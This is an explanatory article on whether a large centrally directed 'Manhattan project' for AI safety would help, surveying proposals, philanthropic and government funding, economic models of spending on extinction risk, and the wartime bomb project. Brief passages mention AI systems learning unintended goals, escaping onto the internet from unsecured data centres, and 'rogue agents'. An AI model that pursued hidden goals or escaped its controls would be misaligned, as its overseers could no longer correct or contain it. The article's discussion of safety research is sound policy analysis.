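# A Manhattan-style project for AI safety: would large-scale funding help or hurt a field with little agreement?

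## What is being proposed and how much is spent now

A Manhattan-style project for AI safety would be a very large, centrally directed research programme to make advanced artificial intelligence safe, modelled on the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Writers in the United States called for such a project in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. Opponents answer that the research is too young and too divided for one body to direct, and that the money would do more good as grants to many independent researchers. The argument was largely hypothetical in 2023 but is less so now, because the field's largest charitable funder expects to commit about six times as much in 2026 as it did in 2024, and shareholders in AI companies have promised to give away far larger sums.

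Most of the argument concerns alignment research, which aims to get AI systems, including ones more capable than people, to pursue the goals their developers intend. This is difficult because developers train a system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of numerical settings until its outputs score well on examples and on human feedback. A system that scores well may have learned the intended goal or another goal that produces the same answers in training but different ones later, and developers cannot yet reliably tell which. Alignment is part of the wider field of AI safety research, which also includes interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained system), evaluation (testing what systems can and will do) and protection against misuse. Most funding figures cover the wider field, so they overstate what alignment itself receives.

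Comparisons with the Manhattan Project combine five features: very large funding, central direction, a deadline, secrecy and state control. Central direction means that a single body decides which problems matter and who works on them. A deadline forces choices before all the evidence is in, and secrecy keeps results from rivals. Under state control, a government owns the programme and can compel others to take part. The label fits best when a programme has the first three features. Secrecy and state control often accompany them but don't have to. For example, a foundation could run a large, tightly directed programme and publish everything it learned. Government funding doesn't require central direction either, since a state could spend billions through open competitions and hardly steer the research.

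Separating these features also helps in assessing criticisms, since an objection to one may not apply to the others. *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Mint, focuses on state control. It argues that the US government started and oversaw the entire bomb project and understood the science it was paying for, and that AI development is the polar opposite in this respect. This objection is relevant to a government-owned project but largely doesn't apply to a privately funded institute. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects more broadly that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

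### The proposals

The most detailed plan is Samuel Hammond's, which he published in Politico and then expanded in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), a post for a US think tank. His project would have five functions:

1. It would bring together the heads of the leading AI companies to disclose their plans in confidence, develop common safety protocols and hold back the race between them.
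2. It would speed up the building of government-owned data centres with an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks, so that a powerful system could not escape onto the internet.
3. It would compel the companies to collaborate on safety and alignment research, and require them to train and test risky models in secure facilities.
4. It would give academics and other outside scientists test sites where they could study the insides of large models.
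5. It would run a cloud platform on which the government could train advanced models for its own use.

Officials in the Department of Energy or another civilian agency would oversee the joint venture and sort AI work into three tiers, much as biologists sort laboratories by hazard. Green work, which uses or extends existing models, could continue as before. For orange work, such as building a model somewhat more powerful than GPT-4 (OpenAI's best system at the time), a company would have to disclose its plans confidentially, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) private. Red work would include very large training runs, which companies could carry out only inside secured government data centres. Officials could use the amount of computation in a training run as a rough marker for the upper two tiers, and Hammond expected them to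 lower the threshold whenever training methods became more efficient.

Under this plan, the state would direct the companies, the machines and access to both, but few of the research ideas. Hammond wanted the existing alignment organisations to have a large say in the research agenda, or to run the project outright. He left the form of funding open, from competitions to small organisations with a single technical target. A reader who thinks alignment researchers disagree too much for anyone to set their agenda could still accept much of the plan.

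*Why we need a "Manhattan Project" for A.I. safety*, a commentary by a sociologist and statistician published in Salon the same month, May 2023, is more ambitious in scope and less specific about organisation. It proposes a "San Francisco Project", a government-funded international scientific megaproject more ambitious than the bomb project. The project would aim to solve the technical problem of safe AI before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any cognitive task a human can. It could be a single air-gapped site that houses researchers and computers, a set of large grants to safety laboratories at several universities, or a series of cash prizes, perhaps with a billion dollars for a complete solution to alignment. In its least centralised forms, the proposal hardly differs from what opponents of a Manhattan project want.

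A third plan, *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment*, is only a paragraph long and involves no government. A funder would set up an institute for hundreds to thousands of researchers and engineers, with computing resources to match the top of the industry. Small specialised teams would do the work, and the institute would help them collaborate. It would offer competitive wages to recruit leading researchers from AI companies, partly for their skills and partly to slow the companies down, and pay stipends to bring students into the field quickly. One reader liked the idea but, having pitched something similar, warned that the Manhattan name may be a poor choice because people associate it so closely with weapons.

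All of these differ from proposals for a state project to build general AI, which aim to produce a powerful system, usually before a rival country does. A safety project is meant to produce knowledge of how to make such a system do what people intend. Hammond's plan combines the two aims. He wanted the US government to build models far more powerful than companies could then afford, including some that officials might have reason to think dangerous, because he saw no other way to learn what such models can do years before they become economical. He conceded that this might produce a superintelligence by accident, and preferred to run that risk under controlled conditions. His reasoning is understandable, but the government would still have built the strongest model in the world. Safety work that also makes AI systems more powerful is called capability spillover, and much of the spillover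 in this plan is deliberate. The Salon commentary, by contrast, says the project must stay strictly on safety to avoid advancing dangerous capabilities.

The opposing proposal also allows large-scale funding, but without central direction. Funders would make many grants to independent researchers and small groups, each pursuing its own approach, and would give priority to people early in their careers. The argument for this depends on how much consensus and maturity the field has. Consensus means that researchers agree on what the problem is, which methods are promising and what counts as progress. Maturity is broader and covers settled theory, shared methods and reliable tests of success. If alignment research has little of either, a central director would have to guess at the right approach and commit most of the field to it, whereas many separate grants would spread the risk across approaches.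 Newcomers would get priority because they have less invested in the existing approaches and more working years ahead of them.

| Proposal | Size | Who sets the research agenda | Deadline | Secrecy | State control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond's project | Several billion dollars or more | Officials and companies, with a large say for alignment groups | Urgent, no date | For the riskiest work | Yes |
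| San Francisco Project | Beyond the bomb project in ambition, no budget | Left open | Before AGI | Not required | Government money, international |
| Alignment institute | Hundreds to thousands of staff | One institute with small teams | None given | None mentioned | No |
| Many independent grants | Any total | The researchers themselves | None | None | Not required |

### Current spending

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest charitable funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone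 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

These totals are commitments, some of which researchers will spend over several years, so spending on research rises more slowly than the totals suggest. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy, is to get more than $70 million over two years. Large single grants also make the totals uneven. One grant of $160 million, to a new alignment organisation called Resolution, makes up close to a sixth of one year's billion-dollar total. Other charitable funders, such as Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, add smaller sums. None of these figures include what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

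The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds roughly a quarter of OpenAI, has far more money, and its spending on safety is much harder to count. Its stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing. It gave away about $41 million that year, though it had acquired the stake only in the autumn. In March 2026 its chair announced that the foundation would invest at least $1 billion over the following year (Taylor, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, 2026). By 4 December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants within eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news service 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

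Only part of that billion is for AI safety, so the full amount does not belong in the safety total. Taylor divided it among life sciences, jobs and the economy, community programmes and what the foundation calls AI resilience. The safety of AI models is one of three starting areas within AI resilience, along with biosecurity and AI's effects on children, and Taylor gave no figure for it. The OpenAI Foundation's larger commitment of $25 billion also covers both AI resilience and curing diseases.

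Hammond put the cost of the original Manhattan Project at $24 billion in 2023 dollars, which he called pocket change for the US government. Spread evenly over the three years from 1942 to the first test in July 1945, that is about $8 billion a year. Coefficient's expected commitments for 2026 are roughly an eighth of that yearly amount.

Safety funding looks smaller still when compared with spending by AI companies. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports that OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, much of it on computing. Cash burn is the amount by which outgoings exceed income, so it leaves out everything that revenue pays for. OpenAI also expected revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, according to the same report, which implies revenue of about $35 billion in 2026 and total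 outgoings of roughly $80 billion. That total excludes much of the capital cost of the data centres, which falls on the firms that rent computing power to OpenAI. On these figures, OpenAI alone spends roughly 80 dollars for every dollar that the largest charitable funder commits to safety. This ratio gives only a sense of proportion, since a good part of OpenAI's spending goes on serving customers, and nobody knows whether safety research needs money in any fixed proportion to that spending.

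### What governments are paying for

The US government has a large research programme that its officials compare to the Manhattan Project, but it funds the use of AI in science. President Trump launched the programme, called the Genesis Mission, in November 2025 under the Department of Energy. On 22 July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments and the selection of 278 projects from over 5,000 applications (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026). The projects cover nuclear and fusion energy, new materials and quantum computing, and the goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years. Universities lead 168 of the projects and national laboratories lead 87, according to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (*美国正式启动创世纪计划*, 2026).

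Genesis has size, state control and something like a deadline. Its central direction is weaker than the label implies, because the department picked the projects by competition. On the day of the announcement, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also released a report urging the government to move research money away from universities and toward individual scientists and AI-ready systems, so the White House was making the case for the big programme and a version of the case for the individual researcher at the same time. For advocates of a safety project, the useful precedent is the budget, because the government found $5 billion for AI research once it had decided that the purpose mattered.

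So far as press coverage shows, no government had publicly announced an AI safety research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project by early December 2026. Small programmes inside agencies can escape notice, but one that large would be hard to miss. The nearest American initiative is a review by a "Super Intelligence" group under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and decide what the federal government should be responsible for, according to *Белият дом дава 120 дни на специалисти да докладват за рисковете*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа that cites the Wall Street Journal. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the November elections, names measures that might win votes from both parties. They include protecting model weights against theft,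 tightening export controls, protecting whistleblowers and requiring incident reports, but none of these is a research budget.

Existing public bodies are also short of people. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the AI safety institutes set up by the United States, Britain and other countries struggle to keep their staff. Berger has an interest in saying so, since he was explaining why philanthropy should step in, but a Federal News Network commentary on the US civil service, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), makes the same point and calls for the government to start rebuilding its expertise at once. Britain funds alignment research directly through a grant programme called the Alignment Project, but on a far smaller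 scale than Genesis.

### The expected wave of donations

Private money will probably pay for any very large programme that comes soon. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees together held roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* calculates that paying out 10 per cent of that a year would yield $37 billion in annual giving for all causes, more than the total cost of the Manhattan Project. Both the asset estimate and the payout rate are uncertain. Ransohoff noted that annual giving could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors paid out faster. It would fall as steeply if valuations dropped and donors paid out more slowly.

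Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, which gave some of the promised funding a market value. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of this funding. The company has put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $74 billion at the price of 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with about $53 billion in shares. The seven founders have pledged 80 per cent of their holdings, about $112 billion at the offer price, but Anthropic's share prospectus describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The news site TechCrunch valued the commitments, excluding those of the founders, at $156 billion on the first day of trading. Two sessions later, the same shares were worth $144 billion.

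Little of this money can be spent before 2027. Most shareholders face a lockup of up to 180 days, and the founders face one of up to a year. Anthropic has not published a timetable for the Public Benefit Fund. Employees may also put shares in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that don't have to pay anything out in a given year.

No one has reserved the money for AI safety either. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report, found charities for the global poor and for wild animals preparing for the same donors. Canelakes lists recent corporate gifts by Anthropic that are also for other causes: $200 million to study and address the effects of AI on the labour market, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. The share that reaches safety research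 is therefore a guess. If a tenth of Ransohoff's $37 billion a year went to AI safety, the field would gain $3.7 billion annually, more than three times the $1 billion mark that Coefficient expects to pass in 2026. At 2 per cent, it would gain about $740 million, less than Coefficient alone expects to commit this year.

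## The economic case for spending far more

Public agencies already put a price on small reductions in the chance of death, and economists can use that price to assess whether the risk from AI would justify a safety budget many times the present one. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies it to the chance that advanced AI kills everyone. Jones, a Stanford economist, concluded that in most of the cases he considered, the United States could justify spending at least 1 per cent of its gross domestic product (GDP) on the problem every year. That comes to more than $310 billion, according to a Stanford article on the research (Gilson, 2026).

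### Pricing a small risk

US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure applies to small changes in risk spread over many people, not to the rescue of a particular person. Avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is therefore worth 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000. GDP per person is about $85,000, so the average American should be willing to give up more than a year's income to remove that risk. If the danger lies within the next twenty years, people can spread the payment over those years at $5,000 a year. That is nearly 6 per cent of GDP per person, which Jones rounds down to 5.

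This calculation counts only what people now alive would pay to stay alive, so a reader who cares little about the far future can still accept it. Jones also points to Covid-19, when the United States gave up economic activity worth about 4 per cent of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 per cent. He treats 1 per cent as a cautious estimate of the risk from AI, since the median answer in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York is less sure of the survey. His *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* lists overconfidence and the framing of questions among the possible biases, and quotes critics who think the organisers wrote the survey from a doomer's point of view.

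The $100,000 is the value per person of removing the whole risk. A programme that cost that much per person but removed only a tenth of the risk would cost more than it was worth, so the calculation also needs an estimate of how much the spending would reduce the risk.

### The model

Jones imagines one decision-maker, who stands for the average person and divides income between consumption now and safety. That person chooses safety spending, x, to make the following as large as possible:

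u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V, where c + x = y

Income is y, consumption is c, and u(c) is the wellbeing from consumption. The probability of extinction is δ(x), which falls as spending, x, rises. V is the value of people's future lives if they survive, and β discounts it slightly because it comes later. Each dollar of x lowers consumption today and raises the chance of survival.

At the best level of spending, the last dollar does equal good in both uses:

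u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V

The left side is the wellbeing from one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the reduction in risk from one more dollar of safety spending, −δ′(x), multiplied by the value of the future.

Rearranging this condition gives a quick estimate. The ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the elasticity of risk (the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent), times the risk, times the value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones uses an elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1 per cent and a value of life of 180, since $10 million is about 180 times what an American consumes in a year. These give safety spending of 1.8 per cent of consumption.

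For fuller results, Jones has to choose a shape for the risk curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀, and no amount of spending can remove more than a fraction φ of it. Each of N people spends x, and α sets how fast the removable part shrinks as spending rises. Because α is hard to picture, Jones sets it through ξ, the share of the removable risk that spending one full year of GDP would eliminate. In his baseline, which is not an optimistic view of research, half the risk is removable and a year's GDP eliminates half of that half. The United States could therefore devote its entire output for a year to safety and lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent.

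Even so, the baseline optimum is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. The table gives the ranges Jones tried and the optimal share when he changed one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Baseline | Range in simulations | Optimal share, lower value | Optimal share, higher value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% | 8.3% (at 0.5%) | 23.2% (at 2%) |
| Fraction of risk that money can remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% | 5.9% (at 20%) | 20.8% (at 80%) |
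| Share of removable risk eliminated by a year's GDP (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% | 7.2% (at 20%) | 12.5% (at 80%) |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million | 8.3% (at $5 million) | 20.2% (at $15 million) |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 | 16.9% (at 5) | 10.2% (at 20) |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing all five assumptions at random from these ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent. When he let the initial risk range up to 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent of GDP, and the share of runs in which optimal spending was zero fell to 13 per cent.

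Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar order of magnitude with a different model. Even at a 1 per cent risk, which they place at the bottom of the range of expert opinion, a planner acting for everyone would pay at least 10 per cent of consumption each year to avoid it. Like the $100,000, this is an estimate of how much it would be worth paying for safety, and it leaves open whether anyone can supply it.

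Jones's x covers anything that lowers the risk, so none of these shares is a research budget. The paper never lists what x includes, but in slides from August 2025, Jones suggests slowing down and investing in safety research, or concentrating on narrow AI such as medical systems. If the Covid analogy holds, growth lost through slower AI development counts as spending too. Joshua Gans, an economist who heard Jones present the paper, argues in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk is to curtail AI progress dramatically, and that no one will do that because AI is too valuable. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk affect AI development, which makes it hard to treat risk reduction and AI development as separate choices.

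### What the result depends on

The zeros matter most for the dispute over a Manhattan-style project. If the first dollar does not reduce risk, and later dollars achieve no more than the first, then δ′(x) is zero at every level of spending. The right side of the condition is then zero, because the value of the future is multiplied by δ′(x). Every dollar therefore does more good as consumption, however terrible extinction would be.

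Jones also finds that spending should be zero even when it would reduce the risk, if the first dollar reduces it too little. His rough test multiplies ξ by the number of years and by what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk, as a fraction of a year's GDP. Spending is worthwhile if the product is more than one. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending is five times less effective, the product is 0.6 and the optimum falls from 15.8 per cent of GDP to zero. The decline is abrupt, from 7.2 per cent of GDP at a ξ of 20 per cent to zero by a ξ of about 15 per cent. Very effective spending also lowers the optimum somewhat, to 12.5 per cent at a ξ of 80 per cent, because less money is then needed.

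The argument about maturity is largely about the value of ξ, which would be high if alignment researchers have workable methods and lack only staff and computers, and low, at least for now, if they don't yet know what to work on. Jones has no data that could settle it. He drew ξ evenly from almost the whole possible range, and in July 2025 he listed evidence on the effectiveness of mitigation spending among his open questions. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, so more than a thousandfold) complained that its summary left out the same number. The commenter added that many people working to reduce AI risk accuse one another of making it worse. If some of them are right, part of the spending increases the risk, which Jones's curve doesn't allow for.

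Converting the baseline result into dollars reveals a further problem. Spending 15.8 per cent of income for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, and in the model it lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000. The equations in both the March 2025 paper and the August slides appear to include one year of spending but ten years of benefit. Counting all ten years of spending, even the first dollar returns only about 40 cents at baseline values, so the optimum is zero. If the initial risk is 5 per cent, the lower of the survey medians, the corrected optimum is about 8 per cent of GDP. Very large spending can therefore still make sense, but only if the risk is higher or research is more effective than Jones's baseline assumes.

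A safety project would cost far less than these shares of GDP, and it can be judged more simply, by how much it would have to lower the risk of extinction to justify its cost. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. A programme costing $24 billion, the price of the original Manhattan Project in 2023 dollars, would therefore pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by seven in a million, which is equivalent to a 1-in-1,400 chance of eliminating a 1 per cent risk. Jones's baseline curve implies that $24 billion would lower the risk by just under three in a million, which is not enough. But he calibrated the curve to spending in the trillions, so it is a poor guide to the effect of the first $24 billion. That money might achieve more than the curve implies if it paid for the best ideas, or less if it paid for the field's early mistakes.

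An opponent of the project therefore has to argue that the money would achieve almost nothing, that it would do harm, or that it would achieve more if split into many separate grants. Arguing that the money would be used inefficiently is not enough. Someone who wants to fund independent researchers would most naturally make the third argument, which accepts the economic case for spending more in total.

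Governments have so far put a much lower price on survival. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly more, but she compares his figures with US spending on asteroid deflection. She estimates that spending, generously, at $3 billion and guesses that it halved the risk of a strike fatal to all or much of the country. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, less than a tenth of the official figure. At that price, the $24 billion programme would need roughly a 1-in-100 chance of eliminating a 1 per cent risk to be worthwhile. This is a much harder test, though many advocates would say that a well-run project could pass it. Chevalier's figure reflects what Congress has been willing to pay, and she suggests that it is so low partly because the public misunderstands small probabilities.

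### Why companies won't pay for enough of it

AI companies have their own reasons to make their systems safe, so anyone arguing for outside money also has to explain what research the companies would leave undone. The usual explanation is that safety knowledge is a public good. One laboratory can use a method for detecting deception in a model without preventing others from using it, and once the method is public, its inventor can't easily charge for it. The inventor pays the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit, so companies do less of this research than would be best for everyone.

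*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this reasoning to two kinds of research. Exploratory research has large upfront costs and its results spread easily to competitors, which is the standard reason for governments to fund basic science. Results from incremental work on a company's own product spread less. The paper says the market very likely supplies too little exploratory safety research, but it leaves open how much of each kind the world will need.

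Harm to outsiders weakens the incentive further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, or when they fall on people who are not customers. Firms that invest heavily in safety may also fall behind faster rivals. Jones calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each laboratory reasons that the others will race regardless of what it does, and that it may be the safest of them.

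Most of this is theory. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and that fear for their reputation might push companies to invest more. Theory also does not always predict too little investment. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model and several others that compete to sell products built on it. Competition generally leads the product companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little, because others keep part of the value that its safety work creates. The model covers harms that users can see, such as toxic output and misinformation. Extinction risk is less visible to customers, so market pressure is probably weaker there.

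The same problem exists between countries. If the United States pays for alignment research, every other country benefits whether or not it contributes. Chevalier points out that hardly anyone outside the United States and Europe spends meaningfully on asteroid defence. She also worries that if one country restrains its own AI industry, others may take more risks. Research that anyone can use avoids that second problem.

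This supports funding safety research from outside the companies, especially exploratory work. It is no reason to put one body in charge, since the standard remedy is public research grants. Jones raises the possibility of taxing GPUs, the chips that run AI, to pay for the research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes a more centralised approach, in which the law would require AI companies to insure themselves through a jointly owned insurer, and they would in effect be paying into a joint venture on safety research.

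### Spending now or later

Even a funder who accepts all of this might wait. Invested money grows, and researchers will know more about dangerous systems when those systems are closer. The philosopher Toby Ord set out the trade-off in a July 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. The case for waiting, which he calls nearsightedness, is that someone working on a distant threat may pick the wrong risk or the wrong approach to it, or do work that mainstream researchers would have done anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same work done later.

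Other kinds of work gain from an early start. It helps to discover sooner that a field is heading the wrong way, and early training is useful for more years. Recruiting compounds because recruits bring in others. Ord thought an hour spent building the movement early could produce a hundred hours of work later. He also considered serial depth, where each step of research has to wait for the one before, so hiring more people at the end can't make up for lost years. He was least certain about this because the business examples he knew suggested a lead of only a couple of years.

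When Ord wrote, the median expert in one survey gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the most prominent researchers gave the same odds for 2050. Those dates were at least 25 years away, and 12 of those years have now passed. By his reasoning, the balance should shift towards direct research as the danger approaches, so a funder who expects such systems within a few years should already be paying for it. Ord argues in a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty should shape the whole portfolio of work.

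*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety and decides each year how much to save, how much to spend on research and how much to spend on influence over AI developers. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is when AGI arrives. The probability of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. A very large project makes most sense if the first billion dollars achieves little and a later billion achieves a lot, which this curve allows and Jones's rules out.

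In most scenarios, the best plan was to spend between 5 and 35 per cent of the available capital each year this decade, whereas funders were spending at most about 3 per cent. The highest rate applied if safety was hard and AGI had even odds of arriving by 2030. If safety was of medium difficulty and AGI had even odds of arriving by 2040, the best rate was about 12 per cent. Cook and Corlouer put the field's capital at $4 billion, so the full range comes to between $200 million and $1.4 billion a year. Coefficient Giving's expected commitments for 2026 already fall within that range, although far more capital might go to AI safety now than in 2022.

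In this model, ten times the starting capital raises the measure of success, a discounted probability, from 0.32 to 0.67. With a tenth of the original capital, the funder does better to save until it can afford the steep part of the curve. These results depend on about 40 inputs, most of them guesses. Cook wrote that he spent at least five minutes thinking about each input, and only five minutes on some.

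The most important guess for a large programme is how much faster research progresses as spending rises. Cook and Corlouer assume that doubling research spending in a year increases that year's progress by 23 per cent, so a tenfold increase in spending roughly doubles progress. They consider 7 to 52 per cent plausible for a doubling, and studies of other sciences offer some evidence on the figure. They keep this figure constant over time, although they say that funders in 2022 lacked good large projects and people to vet them, and that both shortages could ease.

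Cook and Corlouer's assumptions about growth differ from Ord's. Ord expected a movement to grow exponentially, possibly by more than 10 per cent a year, until it had recruited the people who were easiest to reach. He warned that growing too fast could change its values or make it more likely to collapse. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the funder's capital grows by 20 per cent a year at first, slowing to 8.5 per cent over a decade. The funder can turn any amount of it into research in the same year, with no limit on hiring and no time needed for training.

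## What earlier large research programmes needed in order to succeed

Few real programmes have put money to use as quickly as Cook and Corlouer's model assumes, but the wartime bomb project came close. The US government made its first payment for uranium research, $6,000, in February 1940, and by the end of 1945 it had spent about $1.9 billion. The project could spend money this quickly because physicists had worked out most of the theory beforehand, and most of the remaining work was engineering that contractors could share.

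### What physicists knew in 1942

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that a uranium nucleus splits in two when a neutron hits it. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history for the Department of Energy (Gosling, 2010), American physicists had found by March 1940 that slow neutrons split uranium-235, a form of the metal that makes up about one part in 140 of natural uranium. By May 1941 they knew that plutonium, an element that forms when the common uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, splits even more readily. They now had two possible bomb materials. Uranium-235 is chemically identical to uranium-238, so engineers would have to separate the two by a tiny difference in weight. Making plutonium would require a nuclear reactor, which nobody had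 built.

Whether a reactor could work depended on k, the ratio of new neutrons from fission to the neutrons present before. The reaction dies out if k is below 1. In 1941 Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University built graphite structures eight feet or more across, with several tons of uranium oxide inside. These were far too small to sustain a reaction, but by measuring the neutrons at different points the group could calculate k for a structure of unlimited size. That autumn they got 0.87, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Everyone agreed that purer materials and a better layout would raise k, but no one could be sure of getting it past 1. Fermi did so in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

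Physicists on the Manhattan Project all agreed on the meaning of k, the neutron multiplication factor, and they could learn from a small, harmless experiment whether a large one would work. Alignment researchers have no equivalent measure, and they disagree about whether tests on today's AI models predict how more capable ones will behave.

By late 1941 the theory was good enough for experts to predict with some confidence that a uranium bomb would work. That November a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) called it "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". The committee estimated the critical mass, the amount needed for an explosive chain reaction, at 2 to 100 kilograms. The range was wide because no one had enough separated uranium-235 to measure how readily fast neutrons split it. The committee expected bombs within three or four years,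 and the first test came three years and eight months later.

The committee's cost estimate was much worse. It expected the project to cost between $80 million and $130 million, but the project cost at least 14 times as much, partly because it built more kinds of plant than planned. The committee's engineers had refused to estimate time or cost, saying there weren't enough data, so its chairman, Arthur Compton, had to suggest figures himself.

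The report also advised the government to build trial separators and obtain samples of uranium-235 for physical tests, at a cost of millions of dollars, before committing large sums. It recommended putting a development engineer in charge of separation. For research, the committee recommended choosing a few scientists of proven ability, assigning each a major task and letting them spend adequate funds as they saw fit. So even the planners of the classic centrally directed project wanted to fund the part that was still research through something fairly close to independent grants.

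Physicists still had disagreements. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, quotes Smyth's description of the subject as it stood in 1940 as in too many respects "an art, rather than a science", with equally able physicists making conflicting predictions. In the summer of 1942, theorists under Robert Oppenheimer concluded that a bomb would need about twice as much material as they had thought six months earlier. But these disagreements were about quantities, and the physicists largely agreed on which measurements would settle them.

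### Where the money went and how everyone knew it had worked

Most of the Manhattan Project's budget went to factories. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the uranium plants and their support facilities at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost $1.19 billion and the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, cost $390 million, together 84 per cent of the total. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, cost $74 million, or 4 per cent. Research and development, listed separately, cost $70 million.

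In 2023 dollars, those last two items cost about $1.8 billion, or $600 million a year over three years. Some research was paid for from the plant budgets, so the true figure is higher, but it is of the same order as Coefficient Giving's expected commitments for 2026. A programme to match the bomb project's research, without its factories, would not need a Manhattan-sized budget. Anyone who proposes to spend the full amount on alignment should say what the factory money would buy instead, and the obvious candidate is computing power.

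The project also overran its budget by an amount that few public programmes would survive. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, guessed that it would cost $400 million, a fifth of the final bill. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, argues that secrecy hid both the overrun and a change of purpose from Congress. The scientists had started work because they feared a German bomb, and they originally meant their own as a deterrent. By the end the target was Japan, which had no bomb. Gosling sees the secrecy more favourably because it freed General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, from ordinary peacetime politics. On either account, an open programme today would have to defend each overrun while it was happening.

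On 16 July 1945, the Manhattan Project exploded a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert in the Trinity test. Germany had surrendered two months earlier, so the bomb came too late for the purpose that first drew many of the scientists to the project, but everyone who watched the test could see that the device worked.

### Several routes at once

Central direction did not mean betting on one idea. In 1942 nobody knew how to produce bomb material in quantity, and the project had four candidate methods:

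- **Gaseous diffusion:** pumping uranium gas through a barrier with millions of tiny holes per square inch, which the lighter atoms pass more readily.
- **The centrifuge:** spinning the gas so that the heavier atoms move outwards.
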